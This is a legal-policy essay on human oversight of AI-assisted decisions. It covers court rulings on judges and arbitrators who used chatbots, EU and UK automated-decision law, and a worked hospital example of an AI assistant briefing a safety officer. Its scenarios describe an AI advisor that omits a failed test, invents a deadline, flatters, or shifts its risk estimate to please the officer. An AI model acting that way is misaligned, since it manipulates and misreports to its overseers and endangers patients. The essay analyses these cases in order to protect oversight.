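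A rule that only people can decide does not always protect the public. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter that appeared to waive interest if a taxpayer paid a lump sum. After the taxpayer paid, the tax office denied having waived any interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office, reasoning that a decision requires a mental process and nobody had gone through one.

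The third rule is that whoever decides must hear. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Morgan v United States* (1936), after the Secretary of Agriculture had capped what traders at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The traders alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Court held that the person who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first.

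In *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1966), a committee heard farmers' evidence about where they could sell their milk, then sent the board a report that recommended a decision but did not set out the evidence. The board adopted the recommendation. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, set the decision aside but accepted that an accurate summary of the evidence might have been enough.

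The distinction between conclusions and evidence works well for AI briefings. "The change is safe to release" gives the officer a conclusion to adopt, while "All forty adult tests passed, but nobody has tested the change on children's doses" gives evidence to weigh. If the hospital wants the officer to decide, the briefing has to include such evidence.

Finding out whether the person did weigh the evidence is harder. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the traders' lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied. The Court said he should never have been questioned about this, because courts should not probe an official's reasoning any more than a judge's. The law therefore requires decision-makers to think for themselves but usually prevents people from asking them whether they did, so courts have had to rely on what the decision-makers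 wrote.

### A judgment that was 87% copied

The leading case on judges copying their reasons from others is *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). A baby had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge awarded the family about $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's written submissions. A provincial appeal court ordered a new trial.

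The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Courts presume that judges do their duty, so anyone challenging a judgment must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. Copying alone does not show this. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested independent thought about the case.

The Court then reviewed the judgment on its merits and upheld the finding of liability against only one of the doctors. Ordinary review therefore caught mistakes that the copying test would have missed. The Court could find them because the judgment, whoever had worded it, gave reasons that a higher court could check against the evidence.

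*Cojocaru* is only partly comparable to AI drafting. The hospital's lawyers had seen and answered the family's submissions before the judge copied from them, whereas nobody else in the courtroom normally sees what a chatbot writes for a judge. The appeal judges could also compare the judgment with the submissions, which made it possible to count the 321 copied paragraphs. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary on a recent Quebec case, raises the possibility that a judge could lawfully copy from a party whose lawyers used AI, and so import an invented case without ever using a chatbot.

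### Colombia: did the judge decide first?

The courts that have reviewed AI-assisted judgments disagree about what to examine. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered the case of a five-year-old boy with autism whose mother could not afford the charges and bus fares for his therapy. An appeal judge had ruled for the family, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied the answers, openly labelled, into the judgment.

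The Constitutional Court held that the judgment was valid. The judge had set out the legal rules, found a matching precedent and resolved the case before turning to ChatGPT, and told the Court so in a statement. The order of the written judgment supported this account. The Court still called the use of ChatGPT improper because the judge had disclosed too little about it. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the body that administers Colombia's courts, adds in its guide to the ruling that some of the copied information was not quite accurate.

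For future cases, the Court required judges to tell the parties when they have used AI, explain how and why, check the output and protect personal data. It lets judges who meet these conditions ask a general chatbot what autism is or where to find the case law, but not how to resolve the case. If an AI makes the decision and no judge assesses it, the decision is invalid.

The distinction between questions is useful, though an answer to a factual question can still steer a decision. The Court's reliance on timing is weaker because, as Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) points out in *Copiar y pegar*, it depends on the judge's own word, and any judge can claim to have decided before consulting ChatGPT. Disclosure doesn't solve this, since a judge who honestly reports using ChatGPT can still be mistaken about how much it affected the decision.

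### Argentina: one line that the judge forgot to delete

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted Raúl Payalef of breaking into a flat and stealing cash, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence appealed over the evidence. While reading the judgment, the appeal judges found the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste." It had been left in by accident, like the chatbot reply in the Colombian draft conviction described earlier.

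In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), all three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel voted to annul the conviction and order a new trial, although the defence had not complained about AI. In Point IV of the annulled judgment, the judge had rejected the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence: a police officer's analysis of security footage and an expert's report comparing the figure in it with Payalef.

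The judges objected that nobody could tell whether the AI had decided the point. The trial judge might have asked it to tidy up a finished text, or given it the facts and adopted its answer. One appeal judge asked whether the AI had information about Payalef's earlier convictions, which could have biased its assessment of the evidence. Another noted that removing the citations had left no way to check the argument.

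In March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed this ruling in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under the decision, courts may review only the reasons a judge states. How the judge arrived at them is secret, and judges need not list the books, colleagues or software they consulted. A court may annul a judgment only for a substantial breach of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party, so uncertainty about how it was drafted is not enough. The province's rules on AI still bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints.

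The high court had good reasons for caution. Annulling a conviction puts witnesses and victims through another trial, and if unexplained drafting were enough to annul one, many sound judgments could be at risk. The trial judge had also announced the verdict aloud and said that the disputed evidence was valid before producing the written reasons. That would have been a respectable defence under Colombia's timing test.

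But the AI-assisted passage referred to the security footage as "presented and reproduced", when the prosecution had never played it at the trial. One of the appeal judges noted this in a footnote. An error like that is better evidence of whether the judge had checked the text than the stray line is, and a court can find it without asking anyone about their private deliberations.

### Quebec: reasons with nothing behind them

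The dispute in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* was about whether a care home had waited too long to claim $1,225,000. Its agreement with the health authority allowed 90 days to give notice of a disagreement, but the notice came almost three years after the authority's final refusal. According to the Quebec Superior Court, the arbitrator heard half a day of argument and dismissed the claim as late. AI had invented every legal authority behind the award's reasoning.

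The Quebec Superior Court (2026) could set the award aside for a serious breach of the agreed procedure. It could not correct legal errors, because people who choose arbitration give up that kind of appeal. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to have that person decide the case. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations to themselves.

The judge added that people who decide cases know they often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to write down the reasons for it. This applies well beyond arbitration. Writing is part of deciding, so a person who hands over the writing loses a chance to change their mind. This weakens the Colombian timing test, because an officer who approves a change and then has the assistant draft the reasons has skipped the stage at which doubts tend to appear.

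The court inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to check the result. *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (Sookman, 2026) reproduces the key passages, including the court's warning that minor or peripheral use of AI might not justify the same outcome.

The result is easier to defend than the inference that the arbitrator didn't decide the case himself. The fake citations prove that he didn't check them, but he could have made that mistake even if the decision was his own. If he added them only after writing the award, as Mayer Brown reports him saying, then he decided first, as the Colombian judge did, and that judge's decision stood.

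A better way to reconcile the two cases is to remove the AI's contribution and see what remains. The Colombian judgment would still be complete and rest on genuine legal sources, while the Quebec decision would be left with an argument that had no authority behind it. The Quebec dismissal may have been legally correct, since the court noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. But another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question, so an arbitrator who looked for real cases might have reconsidered.

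The hospital could apply this to the officer's approvals. An approval may stand if the officer's file contains test results and a record of a conversation with the pharmacist, even if the assistant polished the wording, but it has no independent support if the file contains only the assistant's text.

| Decision | What the court examined | Outcome | What the approach could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
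| Colombia, 2024 | Whether the judge decided before using AI | Valid | A judge who wrongly claims to have decided first |
| Esquel, 2025 | Whether anyone could trace how the AI was used | Conviction annulled | A judge who deletes the traces |
| Chubut, 2026 | Whether the stated reasons hold up and anyone suffered real harm | Annulment reversed | A delegated decision with good reasons |
| Quebec, 2026 | Whether the AI's errors were central to the reasons | Award set aside | A delegated decision with genuine authorities |

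The Quebec and Chubut rulings conflict less than they seem to. A convicted person in Chubut can ask an appeal court to re-examine the evidence, so annulling the judgment is not the only protection. The care home in Quebec had no such appeal. The Quebec judge recognised this and left open whether a court with the power to review the merits might uphold a sound decision despite the AI's role in it.

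### What good reasons can still show

Each of these cases became known because someone was careless or candid. The Quebec arbitrator didn't look up the citations, the Esquel judge left a stray line in the ruling, and the Colombian judge volunteered the information. Software can also check citations, so invented cases will probably become a less useful clue. A decision-maker who delegates everything to a good model and reads the result once for stray phrases would leave a file that looks like careful work.

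This is a serious problem for the Chubut high court's approach. Good reasons used to be some evidence that a person had thought about a decision, because they were hard to write without doing so. Suppose 80% of the hospital's approvals are properly considered. Officers who have considered a change write convincing reasons 90% of the time, and officers who merely signed do so 30% of the time. An approval with convincing reasons is then about 92% likely to have been properly considered. If an assistant writes the reasons and they are convincing 95% of the time in both cases, that likelihood is only 80%, the same as for any approval, because the reasons may be better but are no longer evidence of whether the officer considered the change.

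A reader can still judge whether a decision is defensible by checking in its reasons whether the footage was played, whether the cited case exists, and whether the conclusion follows. *Administrative Law Matters* expresses optimism that AI could help tribunals give clearer and better justified reasons than people manage alone, which would make these checks easier. A correct decision with clear reasons matters a great deal to someone who has lost a benefit claim, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

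Reviewing the assistant's stated reasons works as oversight only if the reviewer can compare them with something the assistant did not write. If the assistant has overlooked the children's doses, its reasons for approval will overlook them too and will read just as well. A reviewer who has only those reasons lacks the same information.

One possible compromise is to start with the stated reasons and look behind them when there is cause for suspicion. *Administrative Law Matters* suggests that invented sources or other visible signs of AI use in a decision might justify lifting the secrecy of deliberation. The decision-maker would then have to explain how they used the AI and hand over the prompts. American law already has a similar exception. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed questions about an official's reasoning when there is a strong showing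 of bad faith or improper behaviour.

The compromise would have helped in Esquel, where nobody learned what the trial judge had typed. It would also reward people who are better at hiding their use of AI. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that tracing AI use mostly catches carelessness, but he thinks it is necessary because someone who delegates in private currently runs almost no risk. He would have judges record their queries and the answers, verify the content, tell the parties, and formally declare that they adopt the reasoning as their own. The declaration would not prove that a judge had thought about the case, but it would establish who is responsible for the decision.

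A hospital can go further than a court and require records from the start, without waiting for a suspicious phrase to turn up. Judges keep their deliberations secret to protect their independence from governments and litigants, but a safety officer has no similar claim to privacy over how they approved a software change.

### Haven't judges always signed other people's drafts?

Law clerks draft judgments in many courts without being considered the judge. Giammalva Bonfigli uses this comparison to criticise both the Esquel appeal court and the Colombian court, which relied on the right to be tried by the judge the law appoints. It is hard to see why that right should forbid a machine's draft if it permits a clerk's.

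Philosophers of law distinguish a clerk from a language model on the grounds that the clerk understands the case, while the model only produces plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli replies that the law has never required the person who writes the draft to understand it, only that the person who signs it takes responsibility and can defend it. That seems right, and it avoids making the validity of a judgment depend on what a model "really" understands. A better objection to treating the two alike is that a court can supervise its clerks. It appoints them, can discipline them and can ask them why they left something out. These powers don't guarantee that a busy judge reads a clerk's draft, but the court has nothing comparable with a private chatbot account.

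The comparison with a human clerk also leaves out how widely a model's errors can spread. A clerk who works for one judge makes mistakes more likely in that judge's cases, but if every judge in a province uses the same model, its slant could affect every case of a certain type in the same direction. An appeal judge who uses it too may see nothing unusual in the result.

### How much weight does the machine's output carry?

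The question in data protection law is how far the machine's output determined the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of a score calculated by SCHUFA, a German agency, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. In Germany a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, so treating the score as mere preparation would have left borrowers without protection. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the decision, and the bank could not have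 explained the score because it had not calculated it.

This reasoning, applied loosely to the hospital, would make the assistant's 2% estimate the real decision if the officer nearly always follows the assistant's estimates. Article 22 covers decisions about individual people, so it does not apply to software changes. It is also unclear how the article would apply to a summary, which can influence a decision without giving a score to follow.

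How often people follow a machine is a reasonable trigger for legal protection but a poor measure of their judgment. Suppose the assistant gives the right recommendation on 96 of every 100 changes. An officer who rejects only the four wrong ones follows it 96% of the time and makes no mistakes. An officer who rejects four at random follows it just as often but catches, on average, only 4% of the wrong recommendations. Giammalva Bonfigli reports a similarly ambiguous figure, a 96% success rate after human review, for Prometea, a system that Buenos Aires prosecutors use to suggest outcomes in repetitive cases. If success means that the reviewers agreed, the figure could reflect accurate suggestions, compliant reviewers, or both.

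In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. European regulators had already advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

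This is closer to what oversight needs, because it allows for an officer who investigates and usually agrees with the machine. But it is easier to prove that an officer had competence and authority than that they thought about the decision. All the testers in Anthropic's permission study had the authority to stop the dangerous command, but few used it.

### Designing for disagreement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anyone makes a decision, by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, particularly when a system makes recommendations for human decisions. A separate article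 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

High-risk uses include examining asylum applications and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, though some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

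The article is sensible, but a provider can satisfy much of it with a clear screen, a warning and a working "reject" button. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since general warnings seem to have helped little in experiments. The Act demands more for one use, remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and others can check whether they did. Lawmakers allowed exceptions for police and border work.

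Guidance to judges tends to name tasks instead, and courts disagree about which tasks are safe. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate a decision to any person or program, but that rule doesn't settle when assistance becomes delegation. Guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarising as a potentially useful task, reminds judges to check the summary, and advises against using AI for legal research. By contrast, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in guidelines issued in late 2024, lets its judges use generative AI for secondary legal research, with care, but not to analyse evidence, write reasons or even proofread a draft judgment.

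An invented case is one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone can look it up in a few minutes. Omissions from a summary of the evidence are harder to catch, because the judge has to read the evidence, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The English position makes sense if the main danger is invented cases, which were the embarrassment courts knew best. The New South Wales rule gives up more of AI's benefits, but it keeps AI out of the stage at which a judge is least likely to notice its influence. A hospital that followed the New South Wales rule would let the assistant find the relevant test logs and leave the officer to read them and write the reasons.

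## Which kinds of influence should count as undermining oversight?

No court has settled when an AI advisor's influence undermines an overseer's judgment, but the law on undue influence, bias, misleading reports and delegation supplies most of the parts for a test. The test below is a construction from those doctrines. No court applies it in this form, and each part loses something when it leaves the cases that produced it. It asks five questions about an approval:

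1. What feature of the advice is in issue?
2. By what route could that feature move the decision for reasons unrelated to the merits?
3. Could it have changed the outcome?
4. Did anyone correct it, or did an independent source offset it, before the decision?
5. Who must prove what?

The questions about the feature and its route come from the Australian law on apprehended bias, those about outcome and correction from English planning cases, and the one about proof from the presumption of undue influence.

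### What the questions ask for

A complaint about the briefing can be tested if it names a specific feature rather than just calling the briefing "pushy." If the complaint is that the briefing gave a deadline, for example, someone can remove the deadline and see what difference that makes.

A feature works on the merits when its pull depends on whether the change is safe. An honest briefing can report that the change passed the children's dose tests only if it did pass them, which is likelier for a safe change. But the assistant could write "the wards are looking forward to this" about any change at all. A rough measure of the difference is:

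excess pull = growth in the officer's odds ÷ likelihood ratio of the feature

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the feature appears with a safe change divided by the probability that it appears with an unsafe one. An excess pull of 1 means the officer gave the feature the weight it deserved. Suppose the assistant marks approval as "recommended" for 95% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones. The ratio is about 1.36, so an officer who was 80% sure that a change was safe should become about 84% sure after seeing the label. If the officer becomes 93% sure instead, the odds have grown about 3.3-fold, and dividing that by 1.36 gives an excess pull of about 2.4.

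The hospital will seldom know these figures exactly, but the measure is still useful because it separates how strong an influence is from whether it is legitimate. For example, sound test results might raise the officer's confidence from 80% to 98%, which multiplies the odds by about twelve, with no excess pull.

Whether a feature could have changed the outcome depends on how close the decision was. In the earlier anchoring example, seeing 2% first left the officer 95% sure instead of 88%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If an anchor can't move this officer much further than that, it could have changed any approval given at less than about 96% confidence, but not one given at 99%.

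A correction has to reach the officer before the decision and address the feature itself, as a pharmacist's phone call about a failed test would. Other evidence offsets the feature if the file would still support approval without anything the assistant wrote.

Anyone who doubts the approval should have to identify the feature of the briefing at issue and explain how it could have affected the decision. What happens next should depend on the feature. If the briefing contained a false statement or left out a material fact, the hospital can presume that the officer relied on the briefing, as English courts do with councillors. The team behind the change would then have to show that the outcome would have been the same or that somebody had corrected the problem.

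We shouldn't presume the same of wording, order and layout, because every briefing has them. Anyone who doubts a decision because of them should also have to show that the decision was close or that the evidence on file doesn't explain it. Once the burden of proof shifts, it should fall on the team, which can retrieve the assistant's instructions and drafts.

### Was this decision bent, or is the arrangement unsafe?

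The answers can support either of two findings, and each has its own consequence.

A finding of influence concerns one approval. It requires that a feature of the briefing could realistically have affected the outcome in a way unrelated to the merits, and that nobody corrected it. The hospital should then repeat the decision with a proper briefing, preferably with a different officer, since the original one can't forget the number or the slant. The new decision may well be another approval, and a finding doesn't have to mean that anyone was to blame.

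A finding about the arrangement requires only a feature that is likely to recur and that could influence the officer by an improper route. As with apprehended bias, it doesn't matter what the officer decided. If the team has standing instructions for the assistant to play down failed tests, the hospital should rewrite the instructions or replace the assistant, even if the officer saw through the briefing and refused.

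Whether to redo a decision and whether to change the advisor are often separate questions. If a computer fault drops one test result on one afternoon, the decision needs to be made again, but there is little reason to change the advisor. Replacing a biased assistant doesn't correct the approvals it has already distorted. The hospital would have to review those, starting with the close ones that nothing else on file supports.

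### Eight versions of the dose briefing

In each version below, the officer is 93% sure and approves, the file contains little besides the briefing, and nobody corrects anything before the approval. If the excess pull was about 1.5 or more, the officer would have been below the 90% threshold without it.

| What the briefing does | Repeat the decision? | Change the advisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a strong, true argument | No | No |
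| Marks one option "recommended" | Doubtful: depends on its record | Only if it recommends nearly everything |
| Shows the 2% before the officer makes an estimate | Doubtful: yes if nothing supports the figure | Yes, for changes that are hard to reverse |
| Says "98% safe" instead of "2% harmful" | No, if the officer applies the 90% bar | Give both figures every time |
| Leaves out a failed test | Yes | Yes, unless it was an isolated fault |
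| Invents a deadline | Yes, unless the review was already complete | Yes |
| Flatters the officer | Not for praise alone | Yes |
| Puts two weak options beside the favoured one | Yes, if refusal was not on the list | Yes, if refusal was not on the list |

Suppose the strong argument is that the new version leaves the dose limits alone, changes only how alerts appear on screen, and passed every required test, including the ones for children. An officer who reads that and switches from refusal to approval is doing the job properly. Good writing doesn't alter this, provided the briefing also gives the case against the new version.

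Whether the "recommended" label has too much influence depends on the assistant's record. Given the record described above, the label justified raising the officer's confidence only to 84%, so the approval depended on excess influence and the officer should decide again. But if the assistant had recommended approval for only 20% of unsafe changes, the label would have justified 95% confidence, and an officer who stopped at 93% would have given it slightly too little weight. The briefing could be identical in both cases, so the hospital needs to know how often the assistant recommends unsafe changes before it can judge the label.

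Showing the officer the 2% figure first is harder to judge, because the figure is both an anchor and evidence. If changes that the assistant rated at 2% have proved unsafe about 2% of the time, the officer was right to move a long way towards the figure, and seeing it first did little harm. If nothing supports the figure, the hospital should repeat the decision if the approval was a close call. If there is no record either way, it is a judgment call, but the hospital should probably repeat the decision, because an unsafe approval is much worse than a needless refusal.

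Asking officers to write down their own estimate first would give the hospital something to compare. But it also makes people resist good advice, so it makes most sense for changes that would be hard to reverse.

"98% safe" and "2% harmful" state the same fact, so any difference in their effect, like the one in McNeil's lung cancer experiment, is unrelated to the merits. The written 90% threshold protects this officer because either wording can be checked against it. Someone asked whether a change "seems safe enough" is more easily swayed by the wording. An assistant that writes "98% safe" when it favours a change and "2% harmful" when it doesn't would be slanting its briefings. A fixed format that gives both figures prevents this.

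The failed test is the clearest case. If 30% of unsafe changes and 3% of safe ones fail this test, learning of the failure should cut the officer's odds that the change is safe tenfold, lowering their confidence from 93% to about 57%. Even an officer who had been 98% sure would fall to 83%. If the team can show that the test failed only because the network went down, and that the change passed on a rerun, the approval can stand, although the briefing should have mentioned both runs.

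A deadline isn't evidence that the dose checker is safe or unsafe, but it can affect whether the officer should wait. If the old version really will stop working on Friday, the officer should weigh that before refusing. If the advisor invented the deadline, the officer will weigh a harm that doesn't exist and may stop checking before finding a problem. The hospital should then change the advisor even if this officer had finished the review before reading about Friday, since the next officer may not have.

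One line of praise is unlikely to make a competent officer approve something they would otherwise have refused, so the decision can stand. The advisor should still stop flattering the officer, because flattery can build reliance over many briefings and the officer loses no information without it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the natural conversation and heavy personalisation that make assistants especially helpful also leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

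The verdict is different if the assistant also changes its assessment to please the officer. Stanford Law School says that, in legal advice, an answer should change with the relevant facts and never with the conclusion the user wants. If the assistant puts the same risk at 5% for an officer who sounds doubtful and 2% for one who hopes to approve, it is fitting the figure to the officer's wishes, and any borderline approval that relied on that figure needs to be decided again.

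Including weak alternatives can be honest, because sometimes the other courses are bad and the officer should know that somebody considered them. They do harm when they take the place of an option the officer needs to consider. Suppose the briefing offers a release with monitoring, an overnight release to every ward, and a two-year rewrite of the software. The monitored release, which the briefing favours, looks moderate beside the other two, and refusal isn't listed. Ji points out that people can lack a meaningful choice even when they have many options. The officer should decide again with "refuse" and "ask for more tests" on the list. If both were already there, and as prominent as the rest, the two weak alternatives are no reason to reopen the decision.

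### What philosophers count as manipulation

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates manipulation from honest persuasion, and their accounts sort the eight briefings differently.

Some hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which fits the missing test well but flattery badly, since people can recognise flattery and still warm to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists several open tactics, such as nagging and threatening to sulk. It also lists making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. That may be the most damaging tactic to use on an overseer. A briefing that reminds the officer of two refusals that proved overcautious does something similar, whether or not anyone intended it.

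Others hold that manipulation bypasses reason. This describes an anchor reasonably well, because the officer never decides to be drawn towards 2%. But it doesn't cover the omission of the failed test. An officer who doesn't know about the failure may reason flawlessly from the information provided, and the omission works because the officer reasons well.

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. This account would cover a person who invented the deadline, hid the test or flattered the officer. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may have no view about how an officer ought to think. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also finds the account inadequate.

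In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk defends an "indifference" view, on which influence is manipulative if it isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. For example, someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to chooses the story for what it signals and cares little whether it is true. Klenk used to call this feature "carelessness", but found that the word suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan carefully.

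This view can apply to software. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, and that what a system optimises for can explain its behaviour. If a developer trains the hospital's assistant on how often officers accept its recommendations, the assistant produces "recommended" and "by Friday" because those words led to approvals in the past, not because they help the officer to judge.

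An advisor's indifference to whether it informs the overseer is a good reason to change the advisor, but a poor guide to whether a given decision was sound. An indifferent assistant may report every test in full because this officer approves only after seeing everything, and that approval can stand. Another assistant may omit a failed test even though its developers did everything they could to make it informative. The officer must then decide again, even though nobody has manipulated them in Klenk's sense.

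### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, that it requires a case-by-case assessment, and that the Commission's guidelines on it are non-binding. Those guidelines, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

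- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

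The ban avoids two difficulties that arose in applying the doctrine of undue influence to the dose checker. It covers harm to other people, and it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they can game reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The ban can also cover true statements. The guidelines cite an EU Court of Justice ruling on consumer law that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Their examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A list of forty passed tests that distracts the officer from a failed one is similar.

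Hiding the failed test or inventing the deadline could therefore meet all four conditions if a faulty dose checker is likely to injure patients. The vendor might reply that the assistant hallucinated. The guidelines make some allowance for systems that mislead incidentally, if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But that allowance excludes systems intended or deployed for sensitive contexts, which include health.

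The other briefings would probably not be covered, because the guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion. They describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of the person's ability to weigh the information, and the strong argument fits that description. A "recommended" label or the choice between writing "98% safe" and "2% harmful" would seldom appreciably impair a decision.

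*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025) argues that the ban misses many manipulative practices because EU law rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will. The guidelines partly address this by citing a 2024 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the "average consumer". But under the guidelines, regulators should also read the prohibitions narrowly, because a violation can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

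A narrow ban is reasonable when the penalty is that severe, but it is a poor standard for oversight. If the assistant hides a failed test of a change that could at worst misalign a column on a screen, Article 5 does not apply because no significant harm is likely. Yet the officer's approval is no better evidence that the change is sound than it would be if the stakes were high. A hospital can ask for a second review on much weaker grounds than a regulator needs to impose a fine.

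### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a different standard. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the existing ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards another objective without clearly saying so is probably deceiving consumers.

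Inaccuracy alone would not be deception, so hallucinations are excused. An undisclosed aim would not always be deception either. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the Commission must still show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably.

The proposal's central idea applies easily to the hospital. An officer is entitled to assume that a briefing is meant to help them distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones, and anyone who gives the assistant a different aim should have to tell the officer. But the proposal covers only deliberate steering, and much of an AI advisor's slant may come from training choices whose effects nobody wanted.

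It also relies on disclosure as a remedy. Steptoe reports that a clear and prominent notice could change what consumers reasonably expect, though boilerplate probably would not. Even an excellent notice may do little for an overseer. An officer who reads "This assistant is designed to obtain approvals" still doesn't know whether anyone tested children's doses.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023) argues that disclosing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative, and that the indifference view explains why. For example, an advisor could truthfully explain its 2% estimate by saying "This estimate draws mainly on forty passed tests," but choose that explanation because it directs the officer's attention to the passes.

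The proposal also has a political purpose. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) focuses on "undisclosed ideological objectives" and suggests that Colorado's AI law coerces companies into altering their models' outputs. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection is serious when a federal agency polices what models tell the public, but much weaker when a hospital checks its own briefings about whether a dose checker works.

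### If no briefing is neutral

A more general objection applies to the hospital too. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the FTC proposal, argues that an AI model has no unsteered state, because developers produce whatever accuracy it has through training, instructions and controls. There is also often no best answer to compare an output with. ZwillGen asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of them wrong.

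The same is true of briefings, which have to put something first and choose some wording for the risk. Even a developer who trains a model to resist flattery is steering it, and ZwillGen asks whether such training overrides what users want or prevents an inaccuracy.

A test that compared each briefing with a neutral one would fail for this reason. The five questions compare a briefing with other possible briefings, which is easier. A reader can see that adding the failed test would improve this briefing without knowing what a perfectly neutral one looks like. The hospital can also find out whether its officers catch more unsafe changes with one format than with another. Later events could show whether a dose checker let overdoses through, although they could not show which list of influential Americans was right.

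The objection remains stronger where nobody ever learns the right answer. Officials who decide asylum claims seldom discover whether they believed the right people, and a release reviewer may have to balance safety against speed with no agreed way to weigh them. The questions about false statements and missing facts are still useful in such cases. But the only way to settle disputes about emphasis may be to use a format that someone chose in advance for every case, without knowing which side it would favour.

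ZwillGen wants the FTC to ask instead what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for the claim. This approach fits the question of proof, since a vendor that says its briefings help officers decide well should be able to produce results that show it.

### When framing makes decisions better

Some framing helps. A red box around a failed test draws the officer's attention before the officer has started reasoning, and few people would want to remove it. Its influence is legitimate by the measure above, because tests fail, and red boxes appear, more often when a change is unsafe.

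Deliberately slanting the format can also help. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 changes are unsafe, and that officers using a plain format approve 60 unsafe changes and refuse 40 safe ones. If each unsafe approval counts as nine units of harm and each needless refusal as one, the total harm is 580. A format that emphasizes dangers might reduce unsafe approvals to 30 and raise needless refusals to 120, which lowers the total to 390. The hospital is then better off, even though the officers make 150 mistakes instead of 100.

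A test of compromised oversight that forbade that format would be perverse. Whether the format is acceptable depends on who chose it and why. The hospital openly adopted the format's lean for all changes, to serve the patients the officer protects. The EU guidelines similarly allow a language course to use subliminal techniques, provided that the course is transparent and the learner freely agrees to it. If the team behind a change had picked the format to suit that change, the officer would have good reason to complain.

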